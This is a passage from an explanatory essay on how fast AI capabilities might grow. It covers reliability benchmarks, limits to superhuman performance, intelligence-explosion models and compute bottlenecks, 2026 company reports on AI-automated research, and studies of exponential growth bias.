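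A few mistakes are enough to pull this stricter score down. If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all right is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Five right answers out of six give 5/15, or one third. A single wrong answer to one question therefore cuts the score for its whole family to a third, even if the model answers the other three questions perfectly. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29 points behind on the strict measure.

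GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. It was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries, so if its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 tries at a question right about 70 per cent of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). The real figure was 92.4 per cent. An employer could learn which tasks such a model usually fails and avoid giving it those. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

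This doesn't prove that people are more reliable. One person working alone got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone to answer the same question repeatedly. A person with 90.8 per cent accuracy whose errors fell at random would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. The questions were also chosen because models had failed them, so they make AI look worse than a random sample of everyday questions would.

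Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. This weakness may be due more to how companies have trained these models so far than to any limit on machines.

### What could stop progress at the top

In chess, nothing happened at human level to slow the machines down. Between 1957 and 2006 the best program gained about 43 rating points a year. Between 2006 and 2020 it gained about 47 a year and reached 3558. A player who is rated D points above an opponent can expect to score, on average,

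$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

points per game, with half a point for a draw. Against Carlsen at his peak, the best program of 2020 had an advantage of 676 points, so it could expect about 98 points from 100 games. (The computer ratings come from a separate list, so the gap is approximate.)

Language models are different because they begin by learning to predict text that people wrote. Much of that text is by competent people, far less is by geniuses, and none is by anyone more capable. Developers who relied on imitation alone might therefore see progress slow near the top of the human range. Practice by trial and error avoids this problem because a model can discover methods that no person has written down. But such practice needs results that a computer can check, as in chess, so human level may be an obstacle for some time in work that is harder to check, such as diplomacy or choosing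 a research topic.

Some problems also have a limit on performance that no amount of intelligence could raise. In 2007 researchers solved draughts by working out perfect play. Their program never loses, so a superintelligence could at best draw with it. Each ARC-AGI-3 level has a minimum number of moves, so a machine can't be a thousand times more efficient than a person who finishes in 20 moves. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss more than half the time, and no historian can recover a letter that burned before anyone copied it.

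In other tasks the limit can rise, but only slowly. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If a forecaster measures today's weather a thousand times more accurately, the errors need about ten more doublings to reach their former size, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The forecast therefore stays useful for about 20 more days. A second thousandfold improvement would add only another 20.

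Computation imposes limits as well. If a lock has a million combinations and gives no hint when a guess is close, any guesser needs half a million tries on average. But a skilled locksmith might instead listen to the mechanism, take off the hinges or call the owner. Proofs that a problem is hard apply only to the problem as stated, and a more capable mind may find an easier one that serves the same purpose. Many supposed computational limits are also unproven.

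Yudkowsky responds to arguments from limits by saying that people are nowhere near those limits. Evolution shaped our brains for hunting and for disputes over food, and a brain with trillions of connections has to concentrate hard to multiply two three-digit numbers. He also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person could have 5,760 of them in a month of 16-hour days. That figure is an upper bound, since many insights have to wait for an experiment or for other insights. The multiplication example is better, because machines now far surpass humans at arithmetic. How far they could surpass us in medicine or politics is unknown, and an expert could reasonably expect the answer to differ between those fields.

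### What "a thousand times more intelligent" could mean

We can call one thing a thousand times greater than another only on a scale with a true zero and equal units, such as length or weight. IQ has neither, because psychologists set the average at 100 and space the other scores by how rare they are. A score of 140 means that few people do better, not that the person is 1.4 times as clever as average. Only about one person in a billion would score 190, and an IQ of 100,000 has no meaning because no population is large enough for a score to be that rare.

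The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, has a similar limitation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind such an index. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and a computer looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores with the curve

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(C - D)}}$$

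where s describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. This lets researchers compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests together.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. In November 2026 *The Epoch Brief* gave Claude Fable 5.2, the newer model, a score of 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. This does not mean that Claude Fable 5.2 is 3 per cent more intelligent, because Epoch could have put the zero anywhere. The index also covers only abilities that somebody has turned into a benchmark, which may be why its two leading models still failed Hong's test of everyday work.

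Elo ratings allow a kind of ratio, because a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. A lead of 1,200 points corresponds to odds of a thousand to one. By that measure, Carlsen at his peak was more than 2,800 times better than an average player, rated about 1500. Few people who talk about a machine a thousand times more intelligent than us mean a gap smaller than the one between Carlsen and an average player.

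François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, suggests measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Efficiency has a true zero and proper units, so ratios make sense, but the ratio depends on which resource we count. GPT-6 Astra was about twice as efficient in moves as the typical person who finished an ARC-AGI-3 level. However, its near-perfect run cost about $340 a game, averaged over the set's 55 games, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The people were therefore more than 25 times as efficient in money.

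## Could AI progress speed itself up, and how quickly?

How soon machines far exceed human ability depends partly on who does AI research. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each gain in their ability could bring the next one sooner. Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind.

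Good's argument implies that machines would keep designing better machines, but not how quickly. The first such machine might need a century to design a slightly better one, which might then need two centuries to design the next. The pace depends on whether machines get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

### From an argument to a formula

People predicted runaway progress long before computers existed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal mining. He later predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted that each technology eventually levels off, but argued that a new one always takes over, which keeps overall progress exponential. Fisher and Severini think that people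 who disagree about AI's future mostly disagree about how history works, not about the technology. This is a fair criticism of Adams and Kurzweil, who extended trend lines, but it applies less to I. J. Good, who proposed a mechanism that researchers can partly measure.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky called the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses its thinking to develop better algorithms or faster computers, which increase the thinking it can put into further improvements. He looked for clues about the returns in chip-making, chess programs and human evolution. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years even though brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which suggested to him that the benefits of extra intelligence had continued to outweigh the energy it used. This is weak evidence about software, because our ancestors didn't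 have to design their own bigger brains. More usefully, he proposed that each side write down its curve of returns so that historical data could rule some out.

Bostrom put the question into a formula in *Superintelligence*:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Bostrom's formula for a system's rate of improvement divides optimisation power by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that people and the system itself put into improving it, and recalcitrance is the resistance to further gains. If the system does all of its own research and recalcitrance stays constant, its ability doubles at regular intervals. The doublings come faster if recalcitrance falls and more slowly if it rises quickly enough. Bostrom also described a crossover, the point at which the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than people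 do. The formula helps people find where they disagree, but it can't settle the disagreement, because recalcitrance can only be estimated by dividing past effort by past progress.

### Sudden or gradual

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of takeoff on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find a few deep insights, improve its AI within weeks or even hours, and overtake the rest of the world. Hanson replied that useful intelligence consists mostly of a vast number of small pieces of knowledge, which many organisations build up and trade, so no project could get that far ahead. But he still thought change could be fast. In his essay *Economics of the Singularity*, published the same year, he calculated that another shift as large as those to farming and industry would leave the world economy doubling every week to a month,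 instead of every 15 years.

Hanson and Yudkowsky have both been partly right so far. Several companies with huge budgets have stayed close to one another in capability, as Hanson expected. But their systems learn many skills from one general training method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for the dispute in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would mean faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

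Christiano expected a slow takeoff because companies rarely go straight to a finished technology. He argued that an AI that does research passably will come before one that does it brilliantly, and will already have sped research up. One counterargument uses Amdahl's law. If AI does 90 per cent of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes ten times faster. At 99 per cent it goes a hundred times faster, and at 100 per cent human speed no longer limits it. Steady progress in AI's abilities could therefore still produce a jump in research speed when AI learns the last few tasks.

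The definition is also weak in practice because world output rises only when businesses use AI. A company could therefore build a superintelligence before economists noticed anything unusual.

### A simple model of feedback

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much research AI systems can do on a fixed stock of computers. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far, and suppose that

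$$S = E^r$$

The number r is how many times S doubles when E doubles once. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that the effort added each month is proportional to S. To double S, the researchers must multiply E by 2<sup>1/r</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much new effort as the one before it, but the researchers supply that effort twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is

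$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{(1-r)/r}$$

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With r = 2, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months. With r = 1, every doubling takes 12 months. With r = 0.5, the next two take 24 and 48 months. The totals soon differ enormously:

| Months until S reaches | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12 | 20.5 | 26.5 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
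| r = 1 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| r = 0.5 | 12 | 36 | 84 | 180 | 372 |

With r = 2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Real software would reach the limit of what its computers allow well before then, and the equation would stop describing it.

S grows in a straight line when r = 0.5, exponentially when r = 1, and faster than any exponential when r = 2. The first two cases match common ways of guessing about the future. If S doubles in the first year, someone who expects the same amount of progress every year will predict that S reaches 4 times its starting level after 36 months. Someone who expects the same percentage growth every year will predict 8 times. If r = 2, S will actually be 68 times its starting level by then, and about 1,800 times four months later, when the two forecasts would be 4.3 and 10 times.

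When AI progress speeds itself up, people who extrapolate in a straight line underestimate it because they leave out compounding, and people who extrapolate exponentially can underestimate it too because they assume a fixed doubling time. A fixed doubling time can also lead to overestimates. If r is 0.5, someone who expects yearly doublings predicts a 32-fold gain after five years, but the actual gain is sixfold.

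Explosive growth is hard to recognize from early data. After six months, the explosive case is the lowest of the three, at 1.37 times the starting level, compared with 1.41 and 1.5 for the others. At 12 months all three are at 2. After two years the explosive case is at 5.8 and the others are at 4 and 3, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide.

The value of r determines whether the doublings speed up, but not how long the first one takes. If a company ran so many AI researchers that the first doubling took one month, every figure in the table would shrink by a factor of 12. The model holds computing power fixed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats this software loop as the classic case. AI could also design better chips and help build more of them, but both need factories, so they would take longer to get going.

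### How large r is

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes the usual way to estimate r, which is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Software becomes more efficient when it needs less computing to get a given result. If a company's research effort doubles while the computing it needs for the same result falls to a quarter, efficiency has doubled twice for one doubling of effort, so r is 2.

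Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and Tom Houlden used a fuller version of the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their middle estimate for r when AI takes over all AI research was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the simple model, r = 1.2 makes each doubling only 11 per cent shorter than the last, so S would take 48 months to grow 32-fold, compared with 60 months under exponential growth. Most of the acceleration in their results comes from a separate assumption that full automation immediately makes progress several times faster, before the feedback adds anything. They also let r fall as the software nears its limits. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

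One reader commenting on the paper objected that such a formal presentation could lead people to mistake crude guesses for evidence. The objection has some merit, because choosing a range from 0.4 to 3.6 means assuming that both a fizzle and an explosion are possible. The calculation can only give the probability of each under that assumption.

Estimates from data don't settle the question either. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The ranges fall on both sides of 1, and the measurements of research effort and its results are very imperfect. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, for which the records are unusually good.

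Even good records can overstate gains in efficiency if new methods help more at larger scales. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and another in 2026 with three times as many. Matching the newer model with the older methods would have taken 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the newer methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had tried them at the 2025 scale, they might have been only 2.5 times as efficient. The smaller figure is the right one to use for a software explosion, because computing power stays nearly fixed.

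Davidson thinks the correction is small in practice, because companies probably compare methods every few months, before their computers have grown much. A small correction can still matter when r is close to 1. With his invented numbers, the growth rate of efficiency falls by about a quarter, which would lower an estimate of r from 1.2 to 0.9 and turn a slight acceleration into a slowdown. He asks AI companies to publish the comparison at equal scale, which would show how much of their measured progress doesn't depend on bigger computers.

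Nobody knows how much extra ability a given gain in efficiency brings, either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI ability has equal steps, so nobody can establish that ability is growing exponentially. Efficiency avoids this problem because it is measured in computing power. An explosion in S would therefore mean that the same computers could do vastly more of the research AI can already do, but it would not necessarily produce far deeper ideas.

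The AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from today's partly automated research instead of the day when AI does all of it. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will be able to do all the programming. It treats "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, as a separate ability that improves at its own pace, and includes growing computing power for experiments as another input. Whether progress takes off depends largely on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find, rather than on a single r.

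The AI Futures Model has many parts, but its predictions can depend heavily on one of them. *Over eight months of progress in two*, written after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, considered the case where time horizons double every month. With that doubling time and standard values for everything else, the model predicted an AI that could automate all AI research by January 2027. The same doubling time would have raised the time horizon from 87 hours to 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The time horizon reported in November was about one working week, which is less than the 87 hours the calculation began with. Either the starting point was too high, or the two figures came from different kinds of task.

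### Harder ideas and scarce computers

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find. He draws on Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s.

Diminishing returns of this kind don't rule out an explosion, because the model already includes them. With r = 2, each doubling takes 41 per cent more effort than the last and still arrives sooner. In Thorstad's own example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over about 43 years, while research effort doubled about four times. That makes r roughly 5, well above the threshold. No explosion followed, because chips weren't doing the research. Better evidence for Thorstad would be a field in which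 efficiency doubled fewer times than research effort, as may be true of Stockfish.

François Chollet made a broader objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and better-trained scientists. Yet in his view it advances at a steady pace, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. If AI research worked the same way, r would be far below 1 and no explosion could happen. But the comparison depends on how scientific progress is measured, and there is no agreed unit for it. Societies also need decades to double their number of scientists, while a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has a spare computer.

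Chollet also argued that a mind's surroundings limit what it can achieve, however clever it is. For an AI researcher the most important part of those surroundings is the computers on which it tests its ideas. Erdil argued in *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines* (2025), written for Epoch AI, that more thinking can't fully make up for a shortage of them. Economists would describe this with a formula in which research output R depends on labour L and computing power C:

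$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

All three start at 1, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, extra labour helps less and less. With ρ = −1, even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could at most double the rate of research if the computers stayed the same. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times the original rate. If ρ is zero or more, there is no ceiling.

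A ceiling of 2 would prevent an explosion, while a ceiling of 32 would stop the acceleration only after research was covering more than two and a half years of work in a month. The dispute therefore depends on how high the ceiling is, which nobody has established. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from the records of four leading AI companies. Labour replaced computing power easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which accounted for the need for experiments to grow along with the best models.

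People who expect an explosion reply that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model of a given quality, a company can run twice as many tests on the same machines. Researchers who choose experiments well also waste fewer tests. This works best for ideas that a small test can reveal. If a method helps only at the largest scale, as in Davidson's example, someone has to run a large test, which ties up computers that other researchers need.

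A large speedup in one part of AI development can produce a much smaller speedup overall. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at AI companies about 1.6 times faster but overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Engineering is only part of researchers' work, and better algorithms depend on computing power for experiments as well as on that work. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. Thomas Kwa argues that if programmers spend half their time on things other than code, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, then even instant coding can only double their output. They may be able to test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

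Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that once a method is invented, it spreads only as fast as people and institutions change. Factory owners took decades to profit fully from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals have similar reasons to adopt AI slowly, including justified safety rules.

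This is a strong argument against a sudden jump in world output, and so against a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. It is weaker against a software explosion, because an AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt them. The company would still need money for computers, and it may have less if customers adopt AI slowly.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

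Arguments about automated research used to rely on guesses about the future, but companies have begun to measure such research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public follow how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee that work, and how labs use their computing power.

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works entirely alone. "Led" means level 4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work,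 but did none of it entirely alone.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages and sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. The same model therefore did the work and rated it. The rise since February is more convincing than either month's level, because consistently generous ratings would have inflated both months, though not necessarily equally.

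The share of the work Claude does is also different from the resulting gain in speed. If the 26 per cent is a share of working time, and Claude did all of it instantly while nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people still spend time supervising. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation deserves little trust because it is based on such a short record. Companies also tend to automate the easiest tasks first, and by Amdahl's law the last few tasks have the most effect on overall speed.

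One of those late tasks is probably choosing what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude had to pick the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The AI Futures Model depends on this kind of taste, which was improving, though picking one step is much easier than choosing a research programme.

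OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar stage. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects overall progress to increase less than its output of code and experiments because research has many other bottlenecks.

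METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which included interviews with about 15 employees, found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

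That does not mean that AI alone has doubled the speed of progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times faster. This fits Anthropic's statement in August, reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

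The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once but otherwise continued at the same pace. The acceleration became clear once METR included the unreleased models. But METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication was open to several interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

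None of this shows whether r is above 1. While AI is taking over more of the work, progress can speed up even if r is low, because each newly automated task frees people for the others. This source of acceleration runs out when no tasks are left to automate, and only then would the doublings in the simple model start to shorten or lengthen. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year, which is some evidence against a low ceiling, but the company's computing power was growing throughout.

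The overall trend can't settle the matter either. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted later results. One of the curves was hyperbolic, meaning it reaches infinity at a definite date, as the model does with r = 2. On the three measures that had sped up, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for models trained to reason before they answer. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well. One good invention can speed up progress without a feedback loop, and the data so far aren't enough to distinguish that from the start of a loop.

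The same doubt applies to estimates of where past progress came from. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that better algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of it. If so, holding training runs at their present size would leave the larger source of gains in place. But companies discover better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computers. Algorithms have improved quickly while the supply of computers for experiments grew, but the record includes no period in which that supply stood still, which is the case the model describes and Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate.

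How quickly the loop runs will also depend on whether people decide to slow it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, in which only computing power limits the pace, and reports that the company wants the world to be able to slow or pause development before then. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company commit not to train models beyond agreed limits until it could understand and monitor them well enough. He suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later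 stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within such a limit while its models kept getting better at research.

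## Do people misjudge exponential growth and resist conclusions they dislike?

If AI progress compounds, predicting where it will be in ten years requires judging compound growth, which people usually underestimate. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman defined exponential growth bias as a widespread habit of "linearizing" such growth, which means that people who judge it by intuition treat it as if it rose in a straight line. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of the research, adopts their definition.

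In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, Meikle (2018) predicted that people would underestimate AI partly because they misjudge compound growth and partly because of motivated reasoning. They think machines are unlikely to overtake them, he proposed, because they don't want it to happen. He tested eight hypotheses in six studies, and six of the hypotheses held while two failed.

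### Why guesses come out too low

Meikle illustrates the difficulty of judging exponential growth with a disease that one person has on the first day, two people on the second and four on the third. On day 27, less than 1 per cent of the world's population has it, and a week later everyone does.

In the 1970s, psychologists began to measure how people misjudge exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue rising series of numbers by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) cite an experiment in which 90 per cent of participants gave an estimate below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave one below a tenth of it.

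A simple rule described the answers in the 1975 study, according to Wagenaar and Timmers in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. If the true series multiplies by e<sup>b</sup> at each step, people continued it as if it multiplied by

$$\alpha e^{\beta b}$$

where α was about 1 and β was typically below 0.2. Suppose that a series doubles at every step. With β at 0.2, a person continues it as though it grew by 15 per cent a step. Five steps later the true series has grown 32-fold, while the guess has only doubled. By this rule people do compound, but at far too low a rate, so "linearizing" isn't quite the right word. Wagenaar and Timmers also found that people did no better when they saw more of the series.

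In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made considerably smaller errors when they saw falling series instead of rising ones (for example, the land available per person instead of the number of people per square kilometre). About a quarter of those who worked from numbers met the statistical standard. Individuals also differed widely, whereas earlier results had suggested that people hardly differ in how sensitive they are to the rate of growth. Timmers and Wagenaar's explanation is that nearly everyone fails at rising series, which hides who is better at the task.

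*Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the points were noisy. People who knew more mathematics did better, and so did people who saw a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount.

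Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele found that 83 per cent of participants given a daily growth rate expected other people to underestimate the cases in an epidemic, yet the group itself underestimated them. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* describes an experiment with 122 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the news was full of exponential curves. Participants still underestimated the growth by a wide margin, especially when the graph had a linear scale and the epidemic was further along.

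### Doubling times and other remedies

Exponential growth is easier to judge as a doubling time than as a percentage. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele described an epidemic that grows by 9 per cent a day, which turns about 1,000 cases into 13,000 in 30 days. Among people who saw the growth rate, the median answer was 5,000 and 65 per cent guessed too low. Among people who saw the doubling time, the median was 15,000 and 41 per cent guessed too low.

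People seem to guess too low because they allow for some compounding, but not nearly enough. Multiplying 9 per cent by 30 days gives a rise of 270 per cent, to about 3,700 cases, and the median answer of 5,000 is only a little higher. At 9 per cent a day, cases double about every eight days. Someone who knows this can count 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, and get close to the right answer without using percentages. This method works less well when growth is faster and there are more doublings to count. In a second question with faster growth, 90 per cent of people guessed too low when given the growth rate, and 67 per cent did when given the doubling time.

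A short explanation also helps. In March 2020 Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases over a week. Some first read that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports that these participants' estimates curved upwards more than those of people who had read nothing. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports that Lammers and colleagues also helped people by breaking the estimate into smaller arithmetical steps.

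Calculators don't fully correct people's misjudgment of exponential growth, because they don't help someone who chooses the wrong calculation. Foltice (2025), in *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World*, tested 354 American adults on savings and future prices, and found the bias in both, with and without calculators.

METR already describes the growth of its time horizons in doubling times, which are easier to understand than yearly growth rates. Doubling every seven months is the same as growing by about 230 per cent a year, and doubling every 3.6 months is the same as growing tenfold a year. It is unclear whether using doubling times improves readers' guesses about AI, since these experiments were about disease and money.

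### A dollar at compound interest

In his third study, Meikle tested whether people estimate exponential growth less accurately when it is faster or lasts longer. He recruited 455 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the paid-task website he also used for his other studies. Each participant imagined depositing one dollar at a fixed yearly return and guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years without calculating it. Six groups of 72 to 82 people each saw a different rate.

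| Growth a year | Correct after 20 years | Guessed too low | Correct after 40 years | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | 79% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |
| 250% | $76 billion | 99% | $5.8 sextillion | 99% |
| 500% | $3.7 quadrillion | 99% | $13 nonillion | 95% |

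Meikle measured the errors in dollars, which is a poor way to compare the groups. If everyone guessed exactly half the right answer, the error after 20 years would be about $3 at 10 per cent growth and half a million dollars at 100 per cent, even though both groups guessed equally well. But the errors also grew relative to the right answer. At 10 per cent, the median error after 20 years was $3.73, which matches a guess of $3, the straight-line answer of one dollar plus ten cents a year. At 50 per cent, the median error matches a guess of about $40, when the right answer was $3,325. The typical guess was therefore too low by a factor of about two at 10 per cent and about 80 at 50 per cent.

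The average can hide how bad the typical guess was. Meikle reports that at 100 per cent growth over 20 years, the average guess was about a third of the right answer. But the median error was $1.03 million when the right answer was $1.05 million, so a typical guess was nearer to a fiftieth of the right answer. A few very high guesses probably pulled the average up.

People who write about the bias can also miss errors in numbers this large. Meikle later moved to the University of Kansas, whose 2024 press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, quotes him on the choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times. It quotes him as saying that the penny comes to "more than 184 billion dollars". But 2<sup>64</sup> pennies are about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much. A penny reaches 184 billion dollars after only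 about 44 doublings. Somebody may have just used the wrong word, so the mistake isn't evidence of the bias. But 184 billion already looks so large that few readers would think to check whether the correct figure is larger.

### From dollars to machines

Compound interest is an odd substitute for AI, because Meikle told people the growth rate and nobody thinking about AI has one. In his first study, in September 2017, he asked about AI directly. He had 213 people guess the year in which computers or robots would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or had already done it, with "never" as another possible answer.

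| Task | Median guess | Answered "never" | Status in 2017, according to Meikle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a person at matching images | 2020 | 10% | done in 2015 |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2030 | 15% | done in 2016 |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2020 | 7% | done in 2017 |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2020 | 5% | done in 2017 |
| Translate as well as a person | 2025 | 15% | debatable |
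| Write programs comparable to people's | 2030 | 15% | debatable |
| Write news articles that pass for a person's | 2030 | 29% | debatable |
| Produce music that passes for a person's | 2030 | 30% | debatable |
| Host a game show | 2030 | 26% | not done |
| Organise a fundraiser | 2050 | 41% | not done |
| Write a blockbuster screenplay | never | 52% | not done |
| Found a religion | never | 73% | not done |

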